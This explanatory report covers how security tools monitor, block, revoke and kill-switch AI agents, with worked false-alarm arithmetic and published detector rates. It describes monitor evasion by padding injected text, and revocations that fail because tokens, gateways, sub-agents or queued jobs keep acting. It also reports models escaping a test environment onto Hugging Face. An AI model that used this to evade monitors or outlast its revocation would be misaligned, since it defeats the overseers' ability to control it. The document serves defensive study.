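# Failure modes when automated security tools act on AI agents

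## What does an automated security response do to an AI agent?

An automated security response is an action that a security tool takes on its own after it detects something suspicious. It may lock an account, disconnect a laptop from the network or cancel a credential. Organisations have long used these tools against stolen accounts and infected machines, and now also use them on AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions through other software with little step-by-step human direction. A fast response can stop a hijacked agent before anyone has read the alert. It can also stop an agent that is working properly, or only partly stop a harmful one, and it sometimes locks out the staff who need to repair the damage. Few public incidents of this kind involve agents. Most of the evidence comes from responses aimed at people's accounts, the credentials of ordinary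 software and web traffic, and it only partly applies to agents.

### Agents, identities and tools

Most agents are built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, which on its own produces only text. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the loop that turns this text into action. The model plans a step and selects a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the result goes into the agent's working memory before the next round. The loop ends when the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to go on. A tool is any software the agent can call, such as a web browser, a database, or an email or payment service. Some tools let the agent send messages to other agents.

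To use a company's systems, an agent needs an identity (an entry in the company's records that distinguishes it from employees and other programs) and a way to prove it. The proof is often a token, a digital credential that the agent presents with its requests and that usually expires quickly. An agent without a valid token for the payment service can still plan a payment, but the service will reject the request. Many agents act on behalf of a particular employee. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes linking the agent's identity to that employee's, so that someone remains accountable for what the agent does. Identity gets more complicated when an agent creates sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The 2026 guidance on agentic AI from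 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance describes this capability.

An imaginary company uses several AI agents to pay its suppliers. An intake agent reads the invoices in a shared mailbox and passes each one to a matching agent. The matching agent compares the invoice with the purchase orders in the finance database and, at the end of the month, creates sub-agents to help clear the backlog. A payment agent schedules transfers for the approved invoices. All of the agents look up suppliers in the same database. An orchestration layer assigns tasks to the agents and connects them to their tools. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, guidance for Australian government bodies, uses this term for either software or another agent that does this job.

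### From log to recovery

Suppose the payment agent sends forty transfers in ten minutes to a bank account that was added to the supplier database that morning. An attacker may have planted the account number in a forged invoice, or a large supplier may have changed banks and the agent may be paying a month of overdue bills. The company's security tools have to respond before anyone knows which explanation is correct.

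Automated security tools can only work with what the company has logged. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (May 2025), guidance written with partner agencies, describes the systems usually used. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers logs from across a network and analyses them together. This is difficult because two systems may record the same fact under different names or in different time zones. Logs may also be missing. A company that collects them from only ten of its twelve directory servers cannot monitor the other two. With agents, it can also be unclear who did what. If the payment agent works under a clerk's login, its forty transfers look like the clerk's, which is one reason Booth and colleagues want logs that tie each action to the agent's identity.

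The SIEM platform then compares the logs with a baseline of normal activity and uses rules and filters to detect departures from it. Building the baseline takes at least several weeks, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, and if an intruder is on the network during that time, the platform may treat the intruder's activity as normal. Staff then have to keep the baseline up to date as people and machines come and go. That advice concerns networks of human users and conventional software, and agents probably make the job harder. An agent's behaviour can change in an afternoon, when its owner swaps in a new model or connects another tool, whereas a payroll clerk's habits change slowly. Booth and colleagues ask, without yet offering an answer, how a company should limit an agent's permissions when it cannot fully predict which actions the agent will need. The same uncertainty makes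 it hard to define the agent's normal behaviour.

The decision belongs to a second platform, known as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). It carries out predefined responses to events that a SIEM platform, or its own analysis, has detected. The list of actions for a given event is called a playbook. The Australian Signals Directorate describes playbooks as a combination of incident response plans and business continuity plans. In the invoice fleet, if the payment agent makes more than twenty transfers in an hour to an account less than a day old, a playbook might cancel the agent's payment token, hold any transfers still in the queue and page the analyst on call. Staff exercised their judgement when they wrote that rule, perhaps months ago, and on Tuesday evening the platform only checks whether the condition holds.

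How much judgement people can exercise on the evening itself depends on the role the company has given them. With a human in the loop, the platform proposes to cancel the token and waits for the analyst's approval. With a human on the loop, it cancels the token at once, while the analyst watches and can reverse the step. With the human out of the loop, nobody reviews the decision at the time, though someone may do so later if a supplier asks about a missing payment. The same terms also describe supervision of the agent's own work, which is easy to confuse with supervision of the security platform. A rule about one does not settle how closely people must supervise the other. For example, the company could require a clerk to approve every large payment and still let the platform cut off the payment agent without approval. Booth and colleagues describe a range from human approval to autonomous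 action for the agent's actions. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the Australian government's guidance calls for oversight with a human in or on the loop, which also seems to refer to the agent's actions.

The response may take only one command, but recovery takes longer. Someone has to find out whether the forty transfers were fraudulent and, if they were not, issue the payment agent a new token. Someone also has to look for work the response interrupted, such as an invoice that one system lists as paid and another as outstanding. Meanwhile, the matching agent is still running and keeps approving invoices that the payment agent cannot pay.

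The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a SOAR platform that is not properly configured and maintained may mistake regular behaviour by a user or system for an incident, isolate whatever it has flagged and so disrupt services. In a shorter edition of *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* for executives, the agency adds that the platform's actions may also get in the way of human responders. It advises organisations to get accurate alerts from a SIEM platform before they automate any response, and it considers SOAR unsuitable for those without an experienced security team. It says the people who may need to help set up a SOAR platform include developers, who can foresee how a response will affect software built in-house, and lawyers.

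This is expert advice, and the agency reports no measured rate of mistaken responses, but the mechanism is simple enough to apply to agents with little adjustment. A SOAR platform acts on whatever detection it receives, so if no person reviews the detection first, every false positive (something harmless flagged as harmful) causes an interruption. In an ordinary office, that might leave one employee without email for an hour. In the invoice fleet, it stops a stage that every payment has to pass through.

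### Revoke, restrict, change

Cancelling the payment token was one of several actions the platform could have taken. These fall into three kinds, which differ in how much they take away from the agent and how easily staff can undo them.

Revoking a credential or an identity means canceling it so that it no longer grants access. The company can do this narrowly or broadly. If it cancels the payment token, the payment agent can still read the supplier database. If it ends the agent's current session, the agent has to log in again. If it disables the agent's identity, every system that checks that identity should deny the agent access, but a large company has many such systems, which makes this difficult in practice. Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), an existing standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, as one possible way to revoke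 an agent's identity in all of them. In early 2026 they were also seeking public comment on how to manage agents' keys, including how to revoke them, so the standards were far from settled.

Restricting an agent narrows what it can reach or do but leaves its identity in place. The company might take away the payment tool, block the agent's network traffic to anything outside the finance department, cap its spending at a few hundred dollars a day or cut its connection to the model that does its planning. Some access-control systems can impose such limits automatically. Next Generation Access Control, a standard that Booth and colleagues are considering, lets an event trigger a policy update, so a suspicious transfer could automatically tighten the agent's permissions. A restriction suits the Tuesday evening case rather well, because a low spending cap lets small invoices go out as usual while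 the analyst looks into the large ones.

Changing an agent means altering the agent itself or the standing rules it works under. The mildest change is a new guardrail, which is a rule, classifier or second model that checks an agent's inputs or actions and can block them. The company might add one that holds every payment to a recently changed account. A rollback returns the agent's instructions, memory or model to an earlier version. Retraining is the deepest change because it adjusts the model itself. The company might retrain the model on examples of forged invoices, in the hope that the agent will recognise the next one. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples of automated response all revoke or restrict: quarantining a system, separating or blocking network traffic, and revoking credentials.

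Responses that restrict an agent overlap with those that change it, since a new guardrail does both. The practical difference is what remains after the incident. A temporary spending cap ends when the analyst lifts it, and a new token restores the same agent. A changed rule applies to every later invoice. After retraining, the company has a different agent and can restore the old one only if somebody kept a copy.

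Which of these actions is available depends on who is acting, because no single party controls the whole of an agent.

| Who acts | Revoke | Restrict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner (here, the invoice company) | Disable the agent's account in the company's own systems | Remove a tool, lower a spending cap | Rewrite instructions, add a guardrail, go back to an earlier version |
| A cloud or identity provider | Cancel tokens, end sessions | Block traffic to or from the machine that runs the agent | Alter the default access rules that its customers rely on |
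| The model provider | Cancel the customer's key to the model | Slow down or refuse the customer's requests | Retrain the model or withdraw a version of it |

The owner knows the most about the business, and its finance staff could find out with one phone call that the supplier had changed banks. An identity provider such as Okta has access to logins and tokens but not invoices. The model provider has access to the text that passes through its model but generally has no power over the company's payment tokens. The model provider's actions can also affect the most people, since retraining or withdrawing a model affects every customer who relies on it. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced the Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. They did so after OpenAI disclosed that models had got out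 of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to a Quartz report in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). The bill concerns the bottom row of the table and would give the invoice company no new way to stop its own payment agent.

### What a company can buy

On 3 November 2026, the large American security vendor CrowdStrike began selling an AI Kill Switch as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for securing AI agents. CrowdStrike says Guardian finds the agents running on a company's computers, including "shadow" agents that staff have installed without telling the security team.

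The switch works at a gateway, a server that passes an agent's requests to its model. When the security team uses the switch, the gateway blocks those requests, cutting the agent off from the model it uses to plan. The gateway can be CrowdStrike's or another company's, as long as the agent is connected to it. The model provider still serves everyone else. In the terms above, the agent's owner is restricting model access, which does not affect the agent's tokens.

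Accounts of the launch differ on how much more the product can do. In the passages of its announcement that Slashdot reproduces, CrowdStrike says a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that only the block at the gateway was live. Termination on the endpoint, the computer where the agent runs, was due soon but had no date, and CrowdStrike was still developing controls for cloud systems, identities, business applications and browsers. The summary of the company's own blog post (CrowdStrike, 2026) fits this narrower account. It describes the switch as quick control over model access and a foundation for later coordinated containment, where containment means any action that limits what a suspect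 agent can reach or do, up to a full shutdown. A buyer in November 2026 would have been wise to plan on having only the gateway block.

According to CrowdStrike's announcement, an authorised administrator triggers the cut-off switch and an audit trail records each use, so the switch is not an automated response in the strict sense. But CrowdStrike also offers a tool for cloud systems that monitors sensitive data flowing into AI services and lets security teams automate their response to a leak through SOAR workflows.

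Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the trade publication CSO Online that a kill switch may prevent further actions by an AI agent, but does not necessarily reverse transactions the agent has already started or recall messages it has sent. Kaushik added that the outcome depends largely on how quickly the company notices abnormal behaviour and which of its environments the switch covers.

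Noticing that an agent has been hijacked is the hard part. To sell close monitoring, CrowdStrike argues in its marketing that agents reach sensitive data and set off further processes in ways "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity". The same resemblance can make a payment agent doing its job look hijacked, so a tool sensitive enough to catch hijacked agents will sometimes stop legitimate ones.

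Giving the decision to another AI model can provide finer judgement than a fixed playbook, but the security tool may then be an agent itself. Booth and colleagues say their project might cover such agents, which would analyse security information and either recommend actions or take them. They see an elevated risk in this use because security data is so sensitive. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encourages organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber defence, but warns that agents' combination of autonomy, tools and privileges can lead to unintended behaviour and expose them to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

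Unlike the playbook, such an agent could look up the supplier's correspondence on Tuesday evening, find the letter about the new bank and leave the invoice company's payment agent running. To do so, it would need its own identity and tokens, with authority over every other agent in the fleet. It would also be relying on the letter, which the attacker wrote if the account is fraudulent.

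## How often will the tool stop an agent that has done nothing wrong?

The number of mistaken stops depends on how often a security tool wrongly flags a healthy agent and on how many healthy agents there are for each hijacked one. Hijackings are probably rare, so even a tool with a very low error rate can produce mostly false alarms.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, where a session is one run of an agent on a task. This volume is realistic, as *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Uber that processes more than 10,000 sessions a day. Suppose also that attackers compromise one session a day, and that the detector catches 95% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of healthy ones. These last three figures are invented.

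On an average day, the detector raises 0.95 true alarms and 50 false ones (0.5% of the 9,999 healthy agents), so only about 2% of the alarms are correct. If a playbook cancels the agent's token at every alarm, it interrupts 50 healthy agents a day to stop at most one hijacked agent.

The general formula is

p = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where p is the probability that an alarm is right, π is the share of sessions that attackers have compromised, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of healthy sessions that it wrongly flags.

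A higher catch rate barely helps. If the detector caught every compromised session, p would still be about 2%, because the 50 false alarms would remain. But if the false alarm rate fell from 0.5% to 0.01%, the detector would raise about one false alarm a day, and about half of its alarms would be right.

The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. Both wrote about conventional intrusion detection, but the same arithmetic applies to agents.

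Nobody knows π, the share of sessions that are hijacked, for agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, expect successful hijacks to be a small share of real sessions. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, which makes alarms look far more reliable than they would be in a company. When they assumed that 2% of sessions were hijacked, one of their detectors raised 12 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

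### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a response if the possible harm is large enough. Let C be the cost of stopping a healthy agent, and H the harm that stopping a compromised agent averts. Acting on an alarm saves pH on average and costs (1 − p)C on average. Compared with doing nothing, it pays when

pH > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

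Suppose a mistaken stop costs the company $2,000 in late payments and staff time, and a correct one prevents $100,000 in theft. The threshold is then 2,000 / 102,000, or just under 2%. Only 1.86% of the first detector's alarms are correct, slightly below the threshold, so the company would lose an average of about $100 per alarm by stopping the agent.

A milder action lowers the threshold. If the company caps the agent's spending instead, and a mistaken cap costs only $200, the threshold is 0.2%, which the same alarm easily exceeds. A cap might avert less harm, since a thief could still take small sums. If it averted half as much, the threshold would still be only 0.4%.

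The rule compares one action with doing nothing. To choose between two actions, the company has to calculate the average gain per alarm, pH − (1 − p)C, for each. Assume that the cap prevents half the harm. With the first detector, whose alarms are right 2% of the time, the cap gains about $740 per alarm, while the full stop loses money. With the better detector, whose alarms are right about half the time, the full stop gains about $48,000 and the cap about $24,000. So a company with a mediocre detector has good reason to restrict agents and leave their credentials alone.

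This analysis treats each alarm as a separate event, but in practice errors often arrive together. If the company updates the model behind its payment agents, the detector may flag all of them on the same morning. Stopping fifty payment agents at once can cost much more than fifty times $2,000, because no agent is left to take over the work. In 2025, one mistake at Microsoft's identity service Entra set off false alerts and caused lockouts across many organisations. H also falls while a person decides whether to act, because less harm is left to avert.

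Attackers can also change p. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that an attacker plants for the agent to read, the share of attacks that one detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent. If the padded attacks still work, the detector would keep raising false alarms but almost no true ones, and a threshold that made sense when it was set could be badly wrong a few months later. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited included attackers who adapt to the detector.

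### Why healthy agents look suspicious

Many security rules assume that the user is a person. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a monitor that flags anyone who makes 60 or more requests a minute. That limit is reasonable for a person, but software easily exceeds it, and the paper's own test program set off the monitor by sending about 250 samples a second. Rules based on working hours have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes agents at Nuro that do research overnight and hand in their work by morning. If such an agent uses an employee's login, the logs show the employee working in the middle of the night, which a security tool could flag as suspicious.

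Healthy agents also use tools in ways that resemble an attack. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information in the notes an agent keeps between tasks, and the agent later acts on it, for example by sending a message. Healthy agents also consult their notes before sending messages. The detectors tested in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) flagged between 25% and 58% of healthy sessions, including every healthy session in which the agent had consulted its notes first. The paper concludes that a company could not use such a detector on its own to block agents.

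*StepGuard* (2026) breaks down 307 false positives from a guardrail that checks each tool call. In 44% of them, the agent had used a sensitive tool for a legitimate purpose. In another 26%, the agent had come across something suspicious and handled it safely, as the invoice company's intake agent would if it ignored hidden instructions in a forged invoice.

A detector trained on one set of tools may raise false alarms when an agent uses new ones. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from a detector that reads sequences of tool calls, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. A fairly simple remedy is to hide some of the names during training, which kept the rate between 5% and 7%. *Parallax* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a filter that, in its strictest configuration, blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Most of these errors came from a classifier trained to recognise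 malicious text but used to judge file changes and emails. When the developers sent those kinds of action to a different check, the system blocked none of the 50.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour may shift while its public name stays the same, so staff may not know that an update has put their baseline out of date. The detector may also run on a model that changes. At Uber, Li and colleagues keep the models in their detector at fixed versions and rerun their tests before any update.

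### Measured false positive rates

A false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a tool flags, not the share of its alarms that are false. Published rates for agent monitors vary widely. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 216 runs of coding agents, half of which turned harmful partway through. AlignmentCheck is a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. Abbasi and colleagues tested it on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Li and colleagues compared Uber's monitor with three other guardrails.

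Two more measurements are of auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that blocks risky actions without asking the user about each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for real tool calls by the company's employees. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests.

| Monitor | Tested on | Harmless cases flagged or blocked | Harmful cases caught | Source |
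|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed rules | Coding sessions | 77.8% | 86.1% | Felicia and colleagues |
| Language model as judge | Coding sessions | 5.6% | 95.4% | Felicia and colleagues |
| AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo sessions | 17.3% | 90.0% | Abbasi and colleagues |
| AlignmentCheck, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo sessions | 3.8% | 88.3% | Abbasi and colleagues |
| Uber's monitor | Office and coding tasks | 0 of 260 | 28 of 42 | Li and colleagues |
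| Three other guardrails | The same tasks | 30 to 40 of 260 | 8 to 17 of 42 | Li and colleagues |
| Auto mode | Real tool calls | 0.4% | 83% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | Ambiguous requests | 19.8% | 19.0% | Ji and colleagues |

Felicia and colleagues calculate that if 8.1% of sessions were harmful, 60% of the language model judge's alarms would be correct. For the fixed rules, the figure would be 9%, partly because they often fire on ordinary code before the agent has done anything wrong. But in the company with one compromised session in 10,000, even the judge would raise about 560 false alarms a day, and only 0.17% of its alarms would be correct. That rate is too low to justify the $200 spending cap, let alone stopping the agent.

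Some tools do worse than any in the table. A Cisco scanner tested in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of those in which no attack took effect, so its alarms gave almost no information about whether a session was malicious. On the same sessions, a trained detector caught 92.2% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the rest.

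Anthropic's 0.4% is low, but it is a rate per action, so the chance of a mistaken block grows over a long session. If the errors were independent, about a third of healthy sessions with 100 checked actions would include at least one mistaken block. Real errors tend to cluster, which reduces the share of sessions affected. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor set to flag 5% of calls flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if errors were independent. Shutting down the agent at every flag would still stop far too many episodes, so the paper recommends a stricter threshold for halting an agent than for sending a single call to a reviewer.

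Auto mode limits the damage from a mistaken block by stopping only the action and letting the agent continue. Anthropic says this usually leads to one retry, in which the agent finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands the decision to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the process instead, so three mistaken blocks in a row will shut down an agent that has done nothing wrong.

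The two results for auto mode differ by a factor of about fifty, mainly because the tasks were so different. Ji and colleagues gave the agent requests such as cancelling a user's old computing job when similar jobs belonged to other people, and they caution against comparing their rates with those from ordinary traffic. The classifier's mistaken blocks rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones, such as jobs on a production system. This is their most worrying result, because interrupting legitimate work would probably do the most harm in high-risk settings.

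A second check on flagged actions can reduce the number of harmless actions blocked, but it may also let more harmful ones through. Auto mode's fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage, in which the model reasons about the flagged action, reduces this to 0.4%, but in a test of 52 real cases, the share of harmful actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports a much smaller gain from a similar review, which reduced the share of harmless tasks blocked from 33% to 26%.

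Researchers also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Even without an attacker, an agent can try to do something its task does not allow, and blocking that is reasonable. *TACT-Bench* (2026) separates these blocks from blocks of authorised calls. One guardrail blocked something in 2.6% of harmless episodes, and every block stopped a call that the agent had no authority to make. Another blocked something in 24.7% of them, and most of those calls were authorised. It let about half of the authorised calls through later, once the agent had completed a step such as asking for confirmation. It never approved the rest, which occurred in 8.1% of harmless episodes, and the agent failed its task in nearly all of these. The second guardrail's error rate is therefore about 25% if any block in a harmless episode counts as a mistake, or about 8% if only permanent blocks of authorised calls count.

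None of the tests in the table is large enough to establish a false positive rate of 0.01%, the rate at which half of the alarms in the worked example were correct. A tool that makes no mistakes in n harmless cases could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Uber's monitor raised no false alarms in 260 tasks, so its upper limit is a little over 1%, or more than 100 false alarms a day in a fleet of 10,000 sessions. To show a rate of 0.01%, a buyer would need about 30,000 healthy sessions with no false alarms. One tool described in *Owner-Harm* (2026) comes close, with four mistaken blocks in 30,204 real calls. But that rate is again per call rather than per session, the developer reviewed the cases, and the count excludes mistakes that an older rule-based system also made.

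Of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts in daily use, 34% were real problems, 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, such as the company's own security staff testing its defences, and 49% were false. The share of correct alerts is much higher than the 2% in the worked example, probably because the most common real problem was exposed credentials, which occur far more often than hijacking. Li and colleagues describe most other kinds of attack as exceedingly rare. A company should therefore estimate p separately for each kind of alarm, because a tool that is usually right about exposed credentials may still be usually wrong about hijacked agents.

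Uber automated its response only where detection was easy. A simple filter now blocks prompts containing passwords or access keys before they reach the coding agent. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were genuine.

### Anthropic's mistaken bans

In January 2026, Anthropic's abuse filters automatically banned customers who were using flat-rate Claude subscriptions to run agents through OpenCode and similar third-party harnesses. A harness is a program that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools. According to VentureBeat, OpenCode identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. This let customers run agents overnight for a fixed monthly fee, when the same usage would have cost far more at Anthropic's usual price per token (here a unit of text, not a credential).

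On 9 January, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that these harnesses had stopped connecting. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, then explained in a thread on X that the company had tightened its safeguards against software posing as Claude Code. Anthropic had intended that block and did not reverse it, but the bans were a mistake, and by 10 January it had lifted all those it knew about.

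According to Shihipar's thread, the filters had banned accounts before Anthropic tightened its safeguards, while VentureBeat describes the bans as collateral damage from the tightening. If Shihipar's order is right, the fault lay in existing filters that misclassified unusual traffic as abuse. Shihipar also said that third-party harnesses produce unusual traffic and do not send the usage data that Anthropic relies on to diagnose problems.

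The customers were not entirely blameless, since Anthropic says that posing as Claude Code breaks its terms of service. The filters had detected something irregular, but a ban was the wrong response. The bans applied to customers' accounts rather than to individual agents, but an agent that depends on a banned account still loses access to its model.

Neither report gives the number of accounts the filters banned by mistake, and it can't be worked out from Anthropic's general figures. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but this is not a false positive rate. The figures cover every kind of account, some people who were wrongly banned may never have appealed, and calculating the rate would also require the number of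 harmless accounts that Anthropic did not ban.

A similar suspension followed in April, although it is unclear whether a filter or a person made the decision. *Anthropic Temporarily Bans OpenClaw Creator From Accessing Claude* (Speak, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, creator of the popular agent framework OpenClaw, for "suspicious activity". Steinberger posted the notice on X and had access again within hours, after the post had attracted attention, so a less well-known customer might have waited longer.

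## Does revoking an agent's access stop it?

Revoking an agent's access usually prevents it from getting new tokens, but the tokens it already holds may keep working, and tasks it has passed to other software may keep running. Even a revocation that takes effect immediately can cause damage if it stops the agent halfway through a task.

### Tokens that stay valid

An agent gets its access token from an authorization server and shows it to each service it uses. Many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but a service that does this keeps accepting a token the company has revoked until it expires. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation under this design as "extremely hard or even impossible".

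The identity provider Okta advertises a kill switch for agents that it says can "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent misbehaves. Its support page, which is a better guide for emergency planning, describes a slower process in which an administrator manually disables the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorization server. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them explicitly. Okta lists automatic triggers as a future feature and advises customers to rely on SIEM alerts and a written manual procedure until then.

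The delay can matter a great deal. Suppose a token lasts an hour, the agent renews it whenever it expires, and the company cancels it at a random moment. At a service that does not check for revocation, the token has 30 minutes left on average. An agent that takes 100 actions a minute could take 3,000 more in that time, or 6,000 if it had only just renewed the token. In general, the expected number of further actions is

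rL / 2

where r is the number of actions per minute and L is the token's lifetime in minutes. The invoice company's payment agent, which sent forty transfers in ten minutes, could send another 120.

An agent that uses several services may hold a separate token for each, and the company has to wait for all of them to expire. If the agent obtained n one-hour tokens at unrelated times, the wait averages n/(n + 1) hours, or 50 minutes for five tokens.

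Shorter token lifetimes limit what an agent can do after its access is revoked. With the five-minute tokens that *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* considers, the same agent could take only 250 further actions on average, but having to contact the authorization server every five minutes would slow it down. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

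*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) points out that a task may outlast the agent's first access token, so the agent needs some way to renew it. This is often a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent can exchange for new access tokens. If the company cancels the access token but not the refresh token, the agent can get another access token.

### Getting the revocation to every service

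An identity provider can notify services when a user's access is revoked, so that they reject the user's tokens before they expire. In Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, services such as Exchange Online and Teams subscribe to events from Entra, Microsoft's identity service. When an administrator disables a user's account, Entra notifies these services and they reject that user's tokens. Microsoft aims to do this almost immediately but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes, long enough for 1,500 actions in the example above. Because these services no longer rely on expiry, the tokens can last up to 28 hours. If a notification never arrived, an agent could keep its access for much longer than with an ordinary one-hour token.

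This system protects software accounts less than it protects people's. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the version for software covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data. Developers have to opt in, and managed identities, the accounts that Microsoft's cloud manages for software, are not covered. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that, where the system applies, an administrator can end an application's access by marking it as compromised, without waiting 60 to 90 minutes for its token to expire. This could also stop the access of an agent that signs in as an ordinary application, if its tokens support the feature.

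These notifications also need a common format to work between companies. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, approved two standards that provide one (OpenID Foundation, 2025). The Shared Signals Framework sets out how systems send security events to each other, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines messages about changes to a session. With these standards, an identity provider could notify an outside payment service that the invoice company had disabled its payment agent.

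Adoption is at an early stage. Eight organisations tested their software against the final standards in October 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). WorkOS, a vendor of login software, reports that Okta can send these signals, Google Workspace is testing a receiver with selected customers, and Keycloak, an open-source identity server, added support for sending them in May 2026. A narrower profile meant to make products work together is still a draft. The working group decided to revise it and restart the review after feedback in September 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). A company cannot yet assume that the services its agents use will receive a revocation, or that they will act on it if they do.

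A revocation can also be confirmed as received without reaching every gateway that must enforce it. Large systems often place gateways in front of their tools, and each gateway may keep its own saved copy of an agent's permissions. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system in which two relays each forwarded revocations to four gateways. They then cut the link between one relay and its gateways. The relay still confirmed that it had received the revocation, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. Its four gateways let through all 112 actions sent to them, and every one changed a file or a database. The other four gateways blocked everything. After the link was restored, all eight gateways blocked everything.

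Liu and colleagues also tried this with a live agent, revoking its access just after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it did not, the agent made 344 more calls across 20 runs and changed files or databases 145 times. The researchers caused the fault deliberately, so these figures show how bad it can be but don't measure how often it happens. They propose treating a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the files and databases finds no further changes during a set period.

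A simpler system, in which a single gateway checks every request, avoids much of the problem. In *Optional Traps* (2026), such a gateway revoked three agents' access as soon as each one used a credential planted as bait, then denied all 58 of their later requests. Other agents kept their access. But few companies can route everything their agents do through one gateway, especially when the agents use outside services.

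### Work already in motion

An agent's access can also continue under another credential. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, an agent often logs in to an intermediate server, which then logs in to a service such as Salesforce on the agent's behalf. South notes that the protocol does not yet fully standardise this second login, so companies often build their own method. Cancelling the agent's token at the intermediate server may leave that server's access to Salesforce in place.

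Revoking an agent's token also does not stop sub-agents that have their own tokens. If the invoice company's matching agent has created six of these, all six can keep running. The company could revoke everything that descends from the matching agent, but some of those sub-agents may also be working for another agent that has done nothing wrong. *VERA* (2026) proposes that a revocation should name the specific grant of authority the company is withdrawing. Sub-agents with no other valid source of authority would then stop, including any at other companies, and the rest would keep running.

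Queued jobs can outlast both the agent and its tokens. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a job in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but the job is still in the queue. A worker program later picks it up and turns the reservation into a real transaction. Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but would also stop jobs it is doing under someone else's authority.

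One proposed protocol checks an agent's authority again just before a service carries out an action. In a small set of simulated tests, a scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only stopped new authority from being issued. It failed when the service also rejected anything that depended on the old authority. The protocol reports "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, so a service that does not reply never counts as stopped. It requires every service involved to cooperate, and it does not reverse anything that happened before the check was in place.

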